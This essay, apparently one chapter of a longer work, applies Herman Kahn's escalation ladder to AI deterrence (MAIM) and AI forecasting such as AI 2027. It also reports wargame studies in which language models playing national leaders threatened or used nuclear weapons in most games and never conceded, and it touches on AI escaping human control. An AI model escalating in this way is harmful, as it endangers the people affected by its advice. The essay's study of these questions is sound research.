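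MAIM is less frightening than nuclear retaliation, which may make it too weak to deter some governments. Hendrycks and colleagues write that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A government willing to run that risk is unlikely to give up because it might lose a data centre. The best answer from Hendrycks and colleagues is that sabotage can also stop the project, and even a reckless government gains nothing by starting a project that is sure to fail.

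Inexorability is therefore the crucial property, and here MAIM faces Kahn's Type II problem, because the threatened response is to research, which is not an attack on anyone. A leader would have to order sabotage, and perhaps a missile strike, against a nuclear power over a danger that intelligence officers had inferred but nobody had yet seen. The threat of cyberattacks is closer to Type III and more credible, but a rival might repair the damage and continue.

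Covert sabotage also makes MAIM less persuasive as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. This helps an attacker delay a project, but a victim who blames a software bug has not learned that a rival is willing to attack, and so is not deterred. The same uncertainty makes MAIM prone to accidental escalation, since a government might blame a rival for an ordinary hardware failure and retaliate.

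### Red lines, hidden progress and early strikes

The nuclear threshold is clear because a bomb either explodes or does not. AI research has no obvious equivalent, because companies already use AI to help with it and it is hard to say when that help becomes a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and signalling intent among the "wicked problems" that have no neat technical solution, and they urge states to clarify the escalation ladder in advance. Their example ladder ranks only the attacks and omits what a rival's project would have to do to provoke each one, so two governments could agree on the whole list and still disagree about whether anyone had crossed a line.

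A related objection is that progress may be hard to see. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot detect a better algorithm running inside it, so the proposal relies heavily on spying and inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible", and hope they could still work if AI development came to need fewer computers and rely less on large sites. Sabotage would also be harder in that case, because there would be more targets.

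Countries may also be more tempted to strike early under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A country with well-protected nuclear missiles can wait because it could still retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a country that waits too long may face a superintelligence that it can no longer stop. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this danger, recalling that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They propose giving worried states better information and less destructive weapons, so that a government in doubt can ask for an inspection or disrupt a training run without bombing anything. They also suggest off-switches that several states control jointly. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

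This would help if the rival cooperated. But a government that expected sabotage might hide or rush its project instead. Kahn similarly worried about frightening an enemy so much that the enemy would conclude, "better a fearful end than an endless fear".

### Language models on the ladder

Researchers have also used Kahn's ladder to study how AI models behave in a crisis. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He adapted the ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since superseded, played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

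On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time and saw the options described only in words, not numbers. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, which the opponent could not distinguish from a deliberate move.

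Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The share of games in which nuclear weapons were fired may be somewhat lower than 95%, because that figure counts every game that reached the level of tactical use or higher, and the higher levels include strategic threats. In one game, Claude described such threats as "staying below actual nuclear use". Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser attacks by GPT-5.2 to that level.

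Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing.

Deadlines made a large difference, above all for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost every game against its two rivals. In games with one, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. He also notes that the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. A first-strike scare or a threat to the regime might make a player more aggressive even without a deadline.

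Payne also thinks the games support Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. This was true under Payne's rules, which rewarded territorial gains and produced a winner every time. In a real crisis, both governments can lose, and nobody played the same games with human leaders for comparison.

In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which compresses Kahn's 44 rungs to five: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of these in 76 crisis scenarios, and asked each model every version of each question five times.

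The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because each of his games included many choices. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the task, since Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns, while models in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice. Neither figure measures how often AI models choose nuclear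 use in general.

### Does the ladder assume too much calm?

Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, argued in 2009 that Cold War writing on escalation, with Kahn as its main example, was deeply flawed. He said it relied on rational choice, which might be scarce once nuclear weapons had gone off, and presumed that Soviet commanders would respect the ladder's rungs. He wrote that evidence from after the Cold War showed this second assumption to be badly mistaken. *What Kahn Got Wrong* (Tow, 2026) adds that the ladder assumes the two sides understand each other's signals in the same way.

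Scholars disagree about the order of the steps. Kahn placed large conventional wars below nuclear ultimatums, but a standard database of international disputes ranks a nuclear alert below a conventional attack, as Jensen and colleagues found when they designed their five options. Two frightened governments may also disagree about which step is worse.

In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn defended the ladder as "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options rather than a description of how crises unfold. He also believed that this sort of thinking had changed minds. By 1965, when he asked audiences what President Johnson would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York, the overwhelming majority said that he should use the hotline to Moscow. Kahn supposed that five years earlier most people would have chosen a massive reply without further contact, so the change is partly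 his guess. The answers are also not evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done.

The defence works if the ladder is only a list of options, but it is weaker when governments base policy on that list, as Kahn later recommended. In a book published posthumously in 1984, he called escalation dominance "a necessary standard" for deciding how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. That standard makes sense only if Soviet leaders would see the same rungs and back down at the right one. MAIM depends on the same assumption, because a rival is supposed to use its ladder to interpret an attack while the attack is happening.

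## How the forecasts turned out

Kahn said that a scenario was not a prediction, but he also made predictions. Enough time has passed to check many of them. The easiest to check are in *The Year 2000*, his 1967 book with Anthony Wiener about the last third of the twentieth century.

### The Year 2000

Much of the book consists of what Kahn and Wiener called surprise-free projections, in which current trends continue without a major shock. They did not call these projections likely, and wrote that an absence of surprises over thirty years might be the most surprising thing that could happen. If a thousand futures are possible, the surprise-free one may have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any other. They compared the surprise-free projection to the weather forecaster's simplest rule, that tomorrow will be like today, which is often wrong but better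 than any other rule as simple.

A projection like this is hard to grade, because a very different year 2000 would not have refuted it. But the book also has a table of 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each one independently on a five-point scale. Grades 1 and 2 meant the forecast had come true, 3 meant "Not Yet", and 4 and 5 meant it was wrong or baffling. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, with an average grade of 2 or better.

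The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst included human hibernation for hours or for months and nuclear explosives for mining. Outside the table, Kahn and Wiener suspected that fast-breeder nuclear reactors would be widespread by the 1990s, but they were not.

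Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying long-range forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to work this out from the text in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Kahn and Wiener had written that responsible people could be found to argue "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood of happening, which might mean a probability as low as 65%.

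Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book. It contains 25 developments that Kahn and Wiener considered substantially less likely than the first hundred, "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the first hundred a probability above 83%.

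That reading relies heavily on the loose phrase "give or take a factor of five", and the authors may have thought of the two lists as overlapping. On the milder reading, they gave 90 of the innovations a 65% chance each, so they should still have expected about 59 successes, even if they expected none from the other ten. Their calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, was poor on either reading. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who are right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

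He cautions that many of the forecasts were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and that the judges differed greatly over how many had come true. He also notes that there is no baseline, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the same hundred probabilities, so it is unclear whether Kahn and Wiener knew more about the future than their contemporaries did. They were still overconfident, since that depends only on what they claimed and what happened.

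Kahn's political forecasts are harder to score. In *On Thermonuclear War* he had feared a cataclysm before 2000 unless people thought more seriously about strategy. None came, but because the warning was conditional, he could have credited better strategic thinking. His forecast about Angola was clearer. In September 1969 he toured the colony as a guest of the Portuguese government, which was fighting three guerrilla movements there. He predicted that Portugal would win because Angolans would come to prefer colonial rule to rule by "small cliques". Portuguese officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon in 1974, and Angola became independent the next year. *The Year 2000* had warned that almost any day could bring such a turning point, but Kahn's forecast for Angola did not allow for one.

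### The missile gap

American intelligence made the most consequential bad forecast of Kahn's time at RAND. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Committee, which President Eisenhower had appointed and Kahn advised, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A few hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

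In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had chosen not to build many. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND at the time, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the number itself upset him less than what it implied about Soviet aims. The Soviets could have built many more missiles since 1957 but had not, so the analysts had also been wrong to assume that the Soviets were preparing for a first strike.

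RAND's analysts relied on the official estimates and spent years studying how to prevent the attack that seemed possible given those estimates. Ellsberg recalled that nearly everyone there was "obsessed with solving the single problem". He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The Army and Navy disputed the high estimates, with little effect.

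Kahn's own view is harder to establish. He probably accepted the estimates in the late 1950s, as most of his colleagues did, and a coming Soviet lead would have made shelters look more urgent. But his argument for civil defence did not depend on a missile gap, since shelters would also save lives in an attack by a smaller force. He later complained that analysts had concentrated on a calculated Soviet attack and neglected other dangers, but this does not show that he had ever doubted the estimates.

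In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, used the missile gap as a warning to people who believe they are in an AI race. His other example was the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined to beat Hitler to the atomic bomb, although the German government had decided against a full bomb programme in 1942. In both cases, able people who feared a weapon helped bring it about sooner. Belfield worried that something similar would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Experts who understood the dangers might decide that a reckless rival, most likely China, had some chance of building AGI first. They would then back a national sprint to build it, which would cost about $84 billion a year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy.

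Belfield advised them to establish first that the rival was sprinting. They could track its computing power and government spending, and watch for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. He also told them to be wary of secrecy, because the government had classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, which helped the myth persist.

The best reply to Belfield is that some races are real, and a government that waits for proof may lose one. American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield acknowledges this case, and he thinks the Manhattan Project scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew at the time. His argument is therefore strongest as a case for better intelligence about rivals, and it cannot show in advance that a particular race is imaginary.

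American and Chinese companies plainly compete in AI, but that does not mean the Chinese government is running a national sprint. A rival's strong models are weak evidence of such a sprint, just as the Soviet Union's ability to build missiles turned out to be weak evidence that it was building them. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones on a broad index, though they suspected that the true gap was larger. *AI 2027* has the Chinese Communist Party consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they wrote in August 2026 that this had apparently not happened.

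### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI, but most of them had later median forecasts. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. It can be later than the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, when the cumulative probability rises from 45% to 55%.

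Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began writing. It moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but the team kept the earlier date. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), he said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The story could be the most likely path and still be unlikely to happen, like Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection.

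The team has graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measures they had predicted was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Giving every individual prediction equal weight raised the figure to 75%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, partly because of new data and partly because the team had dropped some older predictions.

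*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists misses. The largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the team had chosen. AI companies had worse security than in the scenario, and the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up software research at the beginning of the scenario. However, the chapter about early 2026, "Coding Automation", described events well. The team graded its own predictions, but they were specific and published in advance, so critics can grade them independently.

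Their forecasts of the future have changed much more. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later, mostly because the team had changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. The 2026 revisions moved the forecasts earlier. They concern the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. In August his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

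On 5 November, the nonprofit evaluator METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

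All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The findings of "five months ahead" and "70% to 90% of the predicted pace" are compatible because they use different measures. The August grade averages many measures, while the November comparison uses only the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend most on that speed-up, so it deserves more weight if METR's estimate is right.

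The estimate is uncertain, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central inference. If the acceleration is near the bottom of the range, the five-month lead could disappear. But the investigators found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and the forecasters expected too little progress in August.

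### A race story and its readers

Some readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten judged to be a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next few years. That judgement is not independent, because Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Politicians paid attention too. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, and in September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

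Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. *AI 2027* can support that worry, because its Chinese company is close behind and a reader could conclude that the United States must hurry. But the scenario's "race" ending is a disaster for both countries, and the authors wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2026 they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

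Nobody has shown that the scenario made any government race harder. American officials talked about competing with China long before it came out, and Vance might have given the same answer without reading it. The concern is still reasonable because authors cannot control which part of a story readers act on. Someone who accepts the scenario's dates but doubts that AI will escape human control has a strong reason to want to finish first.

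### RAND on forecasting AGI

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed and checked it. Expected dates for AGI had moved earlier across all these methods, but the dates were unstable. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

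AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting when it will. Forecasters can build one on short-term, well-defined questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on these may not carry over to longer-term, vaguer questions. They cite a study of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. The same limit applies to grading *AI 2027*, since being right about coding in 2026 is some reason to trust a forecaster about coding in 2027, but rather less reason to trust them about what a superintelligence would do.

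Forecasts also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies planned their research around it, and each knew it would fall behind its rivals if it missed that pace, so the prediction helped make itself true. An optimistic AGI forecast can work similarly by attracting money and talent. A forecast can also change events without coming true. Fear of a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor pushed the United States to build missiles quickly, and by 1961 the United States was ahead.

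In their report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single date. They want officials to prepare for the early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest choosing in advance what evidence should prompt a rethink, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Their approach is close to Kahn's view of what scenarios were for. Sarma and colleagues admit that it may not work on the shortest timelines, because AGI could arrive before governments had time to watch the evidence and adjust.

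The advice also does not remove the need for probabilities. In 1958 a large Soviet missile force was plausible and would have been extremely dangerous, so it made sense to plan for one. But building missiles in a hurry was expensive and could provoke the Soviets, so whether to do it depended on how likely the Soviet force was.
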